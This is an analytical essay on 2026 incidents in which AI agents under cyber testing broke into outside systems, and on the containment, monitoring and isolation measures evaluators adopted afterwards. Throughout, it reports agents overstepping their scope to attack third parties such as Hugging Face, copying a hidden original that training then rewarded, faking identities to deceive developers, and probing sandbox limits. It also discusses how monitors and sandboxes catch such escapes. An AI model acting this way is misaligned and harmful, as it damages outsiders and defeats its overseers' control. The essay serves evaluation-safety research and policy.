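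Irregular puts more weight on the set-up. It says that most of the problems it found came from how internet access was controlled, and that the attack on the little-known website shows nothing particularly notable about any specific model. This is a fair statement about hacking skill, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. It is less convincing about behaviour, because Irregular also says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so an open connection alone was not enough to cause an attack.

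OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned, but describes the circumstances as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages from other agents. That combination may well have been rare, but OpenAI's own review found that the tendency behind the agents' behavior had grown during training. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got access to the hidden original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Agents also became more likely to probe systems outside their task during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

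The open connection explains how agents could reach outsiders, but not why models with the same access behaved so differently in AISI's test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI is more cautious about its own case, saying that its choices partly enabled the behaviour and that it cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

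Outsiders have had little opportunity to settle the question. OpenAI restricted Wijk and colleagues to seven agreed questions and a period ending on 13 July, a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they warn that this may have made their picture of those agents too charitable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published version, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

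In late July, shortly before its researchers began work at OpenAI, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would ideally include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks and access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. AISI also plans to have METR review AISI's own incident.

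## What evaluators changed after the incidents, and what it costs in realism

After the incidents, evaluators stopped some tests before changing any. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and on 25 July stopped using the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests and did not announce until 1 October that it could resume most of its work. The first drawback of the new precautions was therefore delay, because testers learned nothing from these tests while they were stopped.

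Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now follows a list of practices and asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same. AISI drew three lessons from its own incident, and OpenAI published a plan for all its research systems.

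| Change | Anthropic, for outside testers | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default, with negotiated exceptions | Only when staff can justify it | None for high-risk runs, except through a service that stores web content |
| Scope | In every prompt, as instructions | Limits on possible overreach set in advance | Restrictions on prompts before a model returns to use |
| Solvable tasks | Confirmed before a run | Checked for the intended route | No commitment in the plan |
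| Live monitoring | Alerts a person and ends the run | Flags or blocks actions | Alerts staff, who pause the work if in doubt |
| Isolation | Hardened sandbox, verified before each test | Tailored to the test | Virtual machines with two separate network barriers |

### Clear scope and solvable tasks

Anthropic wants every prompt to list the permitted targets, actions and networks. It also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. In Irregular's exercises, the claim that Claude had no internet access was false, which gave Claude a reason to think the internet it had reached was simulated.

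There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic replayed moments from the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with small changes to what the model saw:

| Change to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

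A clear prohibition made a difference to Opus 4.7, while more proof that the company was real did not, because the model had already identified it as real. But OpenAI's agents also had clear instructions, and many attacked Hugging Face after identifying it as out of bounds. A written scope is therefore useful, but testers cannot rely on it alone.

Limiting AI agents to a written scope should make tests only slightly less realistic, because human security testers also work within one. The university study that compared AI agents with professionals limited both to 12 sections of the network and still produced useful results. A test loses more realism if the rules prohibit something it is meant to measure, such as deceiving staff, unless the tester supplies simulated employees to deceive.

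Checking that a task has a solution can make a test safer and more accurate, because impossible tasks contributed to the incidents and distorted the scores. But one check at the start may not be enough, because a task can become impossible during the test. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it running, and it then broke into someone else's systems.

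Giving the model a working way to quit the task would have been an easy precaution there. It could also lower scores, since some models abandon tasks they might have solved with more effort. Testers can limit this problem by reporting abandoned runs separately from failed ones.

Solvability is harder to guarantee in the most demanding tests. Irregular's challenges on real products are valuable partly because nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists, and AISI deliberately planted no way into Zero Energy. If testers had to find a solution first, they could use only tasks that people or earlier models had already solved. Anthropic asks only that tasks be solvable "in principle", but it does not explain how testers should show this for an unsolved task.

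### Less access to the internet

By default, Anthropic now allows a cyber test only one outside connection, to the model itself. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and is building finer controls into its cyber ranges to keep as much realism as it can.

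This removes the most direct route by which an agent can hurt an outsider. How much realism is lost depends on what the agent needed the connection for. AISI had opened it so its agents could download tools, and a network that allows approved downloads but blocks messages to strangers could serve that purpose almost as well.

As a compromise, OpenAI lets some high-risk work use a service that holds stored copies of web content. These copies also stay the same from one test to the next. But they cannot reproduce an attacker's ability to use live services.

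Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in late August that AI companies and security firms were still reconsidering how they test. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would also review its outside testing, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run. Irregular argued that the field urgently needed to discuss standards for internet access, and promised an open white paper on best practice.

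None of these organisations has said how far scores fall when a model goes offline. A tester could find out by running the same model on the same range with and without internet access, but would need about 385 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 40%. AISI's published results for its hardest ranges are based on 10 to 12 attempts per model. Counting completed steps instead of full solutions would reduce the number of runs needed, but half of them would still require a live connection, which would bring back the risk that testing offline was meant to remove.

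### Ending a run early

Live monitoring addresses the delays of 2026, when testers took days or months to notice that an agent had attacked an outsider. Anthropic asks its partners to use a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Anthropic's internal version also blocks the action before it takes effect.

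OpenAI leaves more to its staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern, and the most serious alerts reach somebody at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

When a monitor stops a run, the tester does not find out whether the model would have solved the task by permitted means. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, fails in 30, and the monitor stops the other 20. If the tester counts the stopped runs as failures, the success rate is 50%. If the tester leaves them out, it is 62.5%, which is probably too high, because agents seem more likely to go out of scope when they are stuck. The true rate could be from 50% to 70%, and a reader can calculate this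 range only if the tester reports how many runs the monitor stopped.

False alarms would distort the results of long tests most. Testers have not published their monitors' false-alarm rates, but if a monitor wrongly ended an invented 1% of the remaining runs every hour, it would cut off about 14% of runs that needed 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and about 35% of runs that needed 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra. The slower model would look worse than it was, and so would any model on the longest tasks. Pausing a run for a person to check, as OpenAI plans to do, would lose less information than ending it if the tester can restart the run from the same point.

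Monitoring can also improve a measurement. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a monitor catches an agent taking an answer from a source it wasn't allowed to use, the tester can exclude that answer as evidence of hacking skill.

### Stronger isolation

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that did. The company now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers separated from their host machine. Two independent barriers restrict network access, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. If one of these protections fails, the others are meant to keep working.

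Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before a test begins. They do this offline, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. This check is sensible, but it is also a dangerous capability evaluation that needs containment.

Isolation probably reduces realism less than losing internet access does. A simulated company looks the same to an agent however strong the barrier around it, provided the tester has put the necessary software inside. Isolation's larger drawbacks are probably the added engineering time, computing and delay. Irregular's customers usually want results within two or three days, and testers now have to fit more checks into that time. A developer that will not wait longer may get fewer runs, which makes rare successes easier to miss.

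### Towards a shared standard

Government guidance is the closest thing to a common standard so far. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) in November. The guidance covers tests where agents can run code or reach networks, and tests where a model's safeguards have been reduced. The agency recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, giving the agent short-lived passwords that staff can quickly cancel, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is consistent with the mixed evidence on whether written limits on a test's scope work.

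Other efforts are at an earlier stage. In October, AISI invited companies in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it was not trying to impose requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. Anthropic has more immediate leverage over its testers because it can refuse them access to a model. But a tester that works for several developers may have to follow several sets of rules, and scores will be hard to compare if one developer allows internet access and another does not.

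### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

The tendency of OpenAI's models to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when the company switched from the brief, generic instructions it uses to test research models to its production set-up. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result does not show which mattered more. The company's report also identifies the product inconsistently, as ChatGPT in one place and as its coding tool, Codex, in another.

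OpenAI does not say how common the tendency was before it fell, which matters when a company runs tests on a very large scale. If 2% of runs had originally gone out of bounds, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 5,000, and a programme of 20,000 runs would still produce about four such runs. The production set-up would then be a large improvement, but it would not replace isolation.

The result also omits how many tasks the models solved under the new set-up, which is what a capability tester most needs to know. If they solved fewer than before, part of the improvement may have come from trying less hard. In that case, a test that used only the production instructions could underestimate the danger, because an attacker who can write their own instructions would not have to keep OpenAI's.

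### Anthropic's simulated replication

Anthropic tried to reproduce the incidents without connecting anything to a real target. An automated AI auditor simulated the network, websites and people that the tested model encountered. In one scenario, the model could solve a capture-the-flag exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant malicious software or break into a third party's system. In a second scenario, the model had coding tasks that it could not finish without testing the limits of its simulated sandbox.

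| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the capture-the-flag scenario they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Versions of both older models took part in the real incidents. The improvement over time is clearer in the sandbox scenario. Anthropic warns against giving much weight to the exact ranking of the models, because the results depend on how the auditor works.

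The auditor also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In AISI's real exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in 21% of runs, even though AISI counted much milder actions. The tasks differed, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 82% as a forecast.

Anthropic identifies a more basic limit: models took severely harmful action only after saying that something about the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such action only after calling the environment a simulation, which it was. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model thought the computers were real but dismissed the people, who were not real, as bots or actors.

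A model that breaks the rules in a simulation it has correctly recognised might still behave well with a real company, although Mythos 5 also called its surroundings a simulation during the real incident, when it was wrong. The headline rate combines how often a model decides that it is in a simulation with how often it then does harm. A rate of 31% could come from a model that decides this half the time and then does harm in 62% of those cases, or from one that decides it 90% of the time and then does harm in 34%. A more convincing simulation might make the first model much safer, but the second would become less likely to mistake a real company for a fake one only if its judgement improved. Anthropic says that its newer models did better on both counts, but a test in which "this is fake" is always correct cannot show how often they would wrongly say it about a real target.

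A simplified version of the Hugging Face attack gave a clearer result. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that a simulation can distinguish a badly trained model from others, and that flawed training may contribute to such attacks. Anthropic had to create a more dangerous model to get this evidence, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss, but another model simulated the results of all its actions.

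AISI used similar methods to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, sometimes by inventing identities to deceive software developers. Constantin (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. That is close to Anthropic's figures for its newer models, but the scenarios differed, so the similarity may mean nothing. AISI used Petri, a public tool that grew out of Anthropic's auditing software, so the two sets of results may share some weaknesses.

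### What a model can do and what it tends to do

These follow-up experiments measure a model's *propensity*, which is how likely it is to do something in a given situation. Most of the tests in earlier sections measure capability, or what a model can do when it tries. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also treats propensity evaluations as a separate category.

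A model's capability to do something harmful can differ widely from its tendency to do it. A model may be able to break into a company's systems but almost never do so without permission, while a weaker one may try often and fail. One genuine success proves a capability, but a tendency is a rate, and a measured rate means little unless the test situations resemble those the model will meet.

*Propensity Inference*, by AISI researchers Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), measures how a model's situation affects whether it does something that people would disapprove of. The paper uses more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, mostly office work such as handling email, and varies 12 features of those settings independently. Some of the largest effects came from instructions to pursue a goal, conflicts between the model's goals and people's, and instructions about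 acting independently or avoiding misbehaviour.

In early versions of their tests, the researchers typically saw no such behaviour, so they changed the settings until some appeared. The resulting rate partly reflects how hard they looked. They therefore recommend changing one feature and measuring how the behaviour changes, instead of relying on the absolute rate. By that standard, the fall from 69% to zero when Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to keep out is more informative than the 82% for Mythos 5.

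A single test configuration is unlikely to measure both the limit of a model's capability and how the released product tends to behave. To find the limit, a tester removes filters, encourages persistence and allows a large computing budget, whereas a test of the product needs the filters and instructions that customers will have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model solved Zero Energy with its cyber safeguards off, so the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Testers also need to know how a model behaves without its safeguards, because that is the version they have to contain. AISI left GPT-6 Astra's filters off in its simulations for this reason.

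Solvable tasks measure capability more fairly, but testers also need tasks with no permitted solution to see what a model does when it has no legitimate way to succeed. Anthropic now requires outside testers to use solvable exercises, and has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its own simulated tests before release.

Training models to behave well in such cases could also affect capability scores. Anthropic builds training tasks with a genuine obstacle and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazier. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and that the tasks were not particularly responsible for the laziness. But if such training did make a model give up too soon, its lower scores on capability tests would look like a lack of skill.

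## How much underestimation to accept for a safer test

A contained test is less likely to hurt an outsider, but it may miss a capability that a more realistic test would find. Developers therefore have to decide how much accuracy to give up. They don't know most of the quantities the answer depends on, but a rough calculation shows which ones matter most.

### A rule for choosing between two tests

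Suppose a developer can run either a realistic test or a contained one before it releases a model. Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the probability that the model has the dangerous capability
- *L*, the loss if the developer misses it and releases the model with weak safeguards
- *d*, the sensitivity lost by using the contained test
- *q*, the probability that the realistic test causes an incident
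- *H*, the harm that such an incident would do

The contained test makes things worse only when the capability is present and the contained test misses it, but the realistic one would have found it. Its expected extra loss is therefore *p* × *d* × *L*. In return, it avoids an expected harm of *q* × *H*, assuming that the contained test never causes an incident itself. The contained test is the better choice when

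*p* × *d* × *L* < *q* × *H*

The numbers in this example are invented. Each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, and the realistic test takes 5,000 independent runs, so the chance of at least one incident (*q*) is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.39. The model has a 20% chance of having the capability (*p* = 0.2). Missing the capability would cause 1,000 units of harm (*L*), and an incident would cause 50 (*H*).

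Avoiding the risk of an incident then reduces expected harm by 0.39 × 50, or 19.5 units. Each percentage point of lost sensitivity increases expected harm by 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 2 units. The developer should therefore choose the contained test if it loses less than about 10 points of sensitivity. Missing the capability would be 20 times as bad as an incident, but losing 10 points raises the chance of missing it by only 2 percentage points, compared with a 39% chance of an incident.

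### Assuming that the capability is there

The developer can also skip the risky test and protect the model as if it had the capability. But the safeguards take computing power and block some harmless requests, and they may turn out to be unnecessary.

Suppose the realistic test detects the capability 95% of the time and the contained test 80% of the time, and that unneeded safeguards carry a loss of 20 units. The realistic test has an expected loss of 29.5 units, with 10 from missing the capability and 19.5 from incidents. The contained test has an expected loss of 40, all from missing the capability. Assuming the capability is present and applying safeguards has an expected loss of only 16, because there is an 80% chance that the safeguards are unneeded.

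A test is worth running only if its result could change what the developer does. In this example, a model that passes the contained test still has about a 5% chance of having the capability. Without safeguards, the expected loss is then about 48 units, which is more than the safeguards would cost, so the developer should apply them whatever the result. The realistic test could change the decision. If running it caused no incidents, it would reduce the expected loss from 16 units to 10, but that reduction of 6 is smaller than the 19.5 units of expected harm from running the test.

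Small changes to the invented numbers produce a different winner:

| Change to the example | Realistic test | Contained test | Assume the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 40 | **16** |
| The capability is less likely (5%) | 22 | **10** | 19 |
| Unneeded safeguards cost 60 | **29.5** | 40 | 48 |
| Incidents in 1 of 100,000 runs | **12.4** | 40 | 16 |

The last row shows that if better isolation and monitoring make incidents ten times rarer, the realistic test becomes the best option without losing accuracy. A developer should therefore find out how much it can improve containment before giving up realism.

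### Where the rule is weakest

The developer does not know *p*, which is why it is running the test. If *p* is 50% instead of 20%, the contained test is better only if it loses less than 4 points of sensitivity. If *p* is 2%, the contained test is better however much it misses. The developer may find it easier to work backwards from the loss. If the contained test loses 15 points, the two tests are equally good when *p* is 13%, so the developer only has to judge whether *p* is higher or lower than that. But *d* is uncertain too, because elicitation gaps vary widely and nobody has published how much sensitivity a test loses when run offline.

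A very large *L* is a reason to add safeguards without waiting for proof, rather than to accept almost any risk for the sake of realism. If missing the capability meant losing a million units instead of 1,000, the rule would favour the realistic test unless the contained one gave up less than 0.01 points of sensitivity, which no experiment could measure. But the realistic test would still miss the capability 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 10,000 units, whereas the loss from assuming the capability is present would still be 16. The harm from a test could also be extreme, for example if someone stole a model that testers had deliberately made more dangerous.

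The example also treats the 5,000 runs as independent. Suppose the developer runs them in 50 batches of 100, and any fault affects a whole batch. If each run still has a 1-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of any incident falls from 39% to 0.5%. The average number of bad runs stays the same because each incident now involves 100 agents. A developer that used the lower *q* but forgot to raise *H* would think the test was almost harmless. The runs behind the Hugging Face attack were linked like this, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined it.

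An old incident rate may also be useless for a new model, as AISI found when it gave Mythos 5 open internet access.

The rule also has a moral weakness, because it adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. It counts a developer's extra computing bill the same as an equally large loss to a stranger whose data is stolen.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a danger threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing these safeguards before any of its models required them.

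Under this policy, an inconclusive test leads to stronger safeguards, so a cautious tester takes less risk. The policy does not help if a weak test produces a confident low score, because nobody realises the result is inconclusive.

Anthropic limited the burden of its safeguards by making them narrow. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are mainly meant to stop a model from helping with long chains of work rather than to block isolated facts that anyone can look up. The filters require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate requests. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. Unnecessary safeguards, unlike an attack, can be undone, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust its safeguards if later tests showed that the model had not passed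 the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI then gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary rating, and later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Each further rating probably takes less work than the first, because the company has already built the safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a US non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, recommends that other developers follow OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent.

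Neither company stopped testing. Anthropic ran its planning trials on Opus 4, and its policy also required ruling out the need for protections beyond ASL-3. A developer that assumes a model has reached one capability level therefore still has to determine whether it has reached the next, where the possible loss is greater and the safeguards may not exist yet. If they don't, assuming the model has reached that level too means not releasing it.

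The same is true of a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. That may explain why OpenAI treated two products differently in the same year. It could assume ChatGPT agent was dangerous and add filters. Making the same assumption about gpt-oss would have meant giving up the release, so OpenAI had a much stronger reason to build a dangerous version and measure it.

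Precautionary safeguards also have to work. If they prevent only 90% of the loss, the cautious option's total loss in the original example rises from 16 units to 36, still below 48.5 for the realistic test and 56 for the contained one. The safeguards also apply only after release, so they don't protect anyone from an agent that breaks out of a test.

### Margins for what a test may have missed

A developer can keep the contained test and allow for its errors by adding a safety margin, which means acting before a score reaches the danger threshold. Suppose this lower threshold raises the test's sensitivity from 80% to 95%, but also flags 30% of the models that lack the capability. In the original example, the expected loss is then 10 units from missed capabilities and 4.8 from unneeded safeguards. The total of 14.8 is slightly lower than the expected loss from assuming the capability is present,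 and about half that from using the realistic test.

The margin has to be roughly as large as the underestimation. That is hard to know in advance, and it tends to be larger for newer models when the computing budget is fixed.

Few companies explain how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

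Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a margin is generous or token. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk against competitors' models, which could lower standards across the industry. The scores are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the reviewers' judgement and cover companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

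The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers who sign it can more easily show that they are meeting their legal duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, write that a safety margin must account for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed.

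The Code also sets a minimum for elicitation. Developers must at least match what the relevant misusers could get out of the model, and give it the kind of tools it will have in real products. Their testers should have a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with these duties. The practices it recorded included flexible token limits in cyber tests and results based on up to five attempts in weapons tests.

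These duties push developers towards realistic tests, because an attacker can go online and keep trying for weeks. The Code is less detailed about the danger to outsiders during a test. Developers are expected to consider how deeper access for testers could endanger the model's security, and the Code lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself out. Both provisions mainly protect the model. But developers who sign also agree to continue *developing* a model only if its risks are acceptable, and losing control of a model is one of the risks they have to assess. A regulator could reasonably apply that commitment to an agent that escapes during a test.

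Samwald and colleagues also include a way to run fewer risky tests. A developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, with a wide enough margin for uncertainty. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating dangerous work unless the benchmarks are saturated, as Cybench is.

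### The argument over engineered flu viruses

Virologists have had a similar argument. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the best available stand-in for people in flu research. They wanted to know whether nature could produce a strain that spreads between humans. Their work set off a long dispute over gain-of-function research.

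In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that such experiments are acceptable only if their benefits outweigh their risks and no safer method can provide the same benefits. They took both conditions from the Nuremberg Code, which covers experiments on human volunteers, and applied them to research that endangers people who never volunteered.

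They estimate the risk with the same arithmetic as *q*. They put the rate of accidental infections in high-security US laboratories at two per 1,000 laboratory-years, so ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. They cite an estimate that an infected worker would have at least a 10% chance of starting an extensive outbreak, which makes the overall risk about 2% over the decade.

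Fouchier objected that the infection rate came from accidents with bacteria, none of which had spread further. Using the same starting data but allowing for his own laboratory's precautions, he estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, compares this with Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby's estimate of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, which is more than three million times higher. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a later study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the risk of an accidental pandemic from all such US research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, a 50-fold range.

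When experts disagree this much, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, put that burden on the researchers who want to do the experiments. Good past safety records did not satisfy them, because a few safe years would not rule out an unlikely catastrophe. The same standard would suit AI testing. A developer that wants to connect an agent to the internet can estimate the chance of an incident better than anyone else, and it can measure how much accuracy it would lose by testing offline.

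The virologists also disagreed about how closely the experiments matched the real danger. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues argued that only a direct experiment could show with certainty that H5N1 could spread between mammals. Lipsitch and Galvani replied that the results were a poor guide to the next pandemic, because ferrets are not people and a mutation can have different effects in different strains. Casadevall and Michael Imperiale answered that ferrets would then be a poor guide to the danger of the research as well as its benefits.

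That answer does not apply to AI agents, because the realism of an AI test and its danger partly come from different features. Irregular's exercises with fictional targets, for example, were both unrealistic and dangerous. Testers can therefore reduce some of the danger without losing information, which was harder when researchers were studying a virus's ability to spread.

An engineered virus may never exist unless a laboratory makes it, while the AI model already exists and its developer usually plans to release it. That strengthens the case for testing the model, except when testers train a more dangerous version just to measure it. An escaped virus can also spread through a population with no immunity. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less harm than such an outbreak could, and staff could end the runs once they knew about them. AI testers can learn from small failures because they run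 thousands of trials for each model, while virologists had to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from a few accidents with other organisms.

On 28 July 2026, the US government banned federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The policy judges research by its possible consequences instead of relying on a list of pathogens, according to Cobb (2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Some experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. AI testers have the same worry about underestimation. The policy also sets up a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology, including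 research done entirely on computers, but it does not ban using AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### Who takes the risk and who chooses it

Selgelid doubts that any calculation of risks and benefits can settle such questions alone. A study whose benefits outweigh its risks may still be unfair if the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody compensates them for harm. He also thinks decisions should reflect the public's values and willingness to take risks. In AI testing, the developer gets the revenue from a release and the evaluator gets the contract, while Hugging Face and the volunteer maintainers of open-source software had no say in the tests that reached them.

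This also affects which test a developer will choose. Suppose the developer in the original example would bear only a fifth of the loss from a missed capability and a fifth of the harm from an incident, but the full cost of unneeded safeguards. Its own losses would be 5.9 units with the realistic test, 8 with the contained test and 16 with the cautious assumption. The developer would therefore rank the cautious assumption last, even though it is the best option for everyone together. Making developers pay for the harm they cause to outsiders would bring their ranking closer to the ranking for everyone.

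People who reacted to the 2026 incidents disagreed about how much realism to keep. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, defended AISI's design as "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but he thought monitoring built for the test should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was stricter: "You just don't test without monitoring." Both positions are compatible with a realistic test if someone monitors it.

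Other experts wanted testers to use "air-gapped" systems, with no connection to an outside network, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Some critics wanted companies to slow down. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded a non-profit that aims to stop the development of superintelligence, said the industry was unprepared to contain the models it was building. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to find a way to slow the technology if progress became too rapid. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but their statements after the incidents suggested that they expected to carry on after updating their tests. OpenAI did delay the release of its Astra model in August, because it feared that hackers could use the model to overwhelm defenders.

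More time would make both underestimation and incidents less likely, because hurried testers run fewer attempts and check less. Chris Canal, co-founder of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*AI's alarming new skill*) that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a new model before its release and now sometimes have as little as five days. The EU's Code suggests at least four working weeks for most tests. Part of the conflict between realism and safety therefore comes from the release schedule. A developer that allows another month of testing bears the loss from the delay itself, while much of the damage from a rushed test that goes wrong falls on outsiders.

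### Liability and the EU inquiries

Martin wants clearer civil liability for failures in testing, though he is wary of passing new laws after every incident. In the summer of 2026, 15 Republican US state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies, and instructed it to keep its records. Democratic members of Congress demanded more information from both companies, and one member wanted their chief executives to testify.

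California already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety policy, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law could discourage companies from promising a precise safety margin, because it is easier to show that they broke that promise than a promise of an "appropriate" margin. Legislators may therefore need to require precise margins as well as punish violations.

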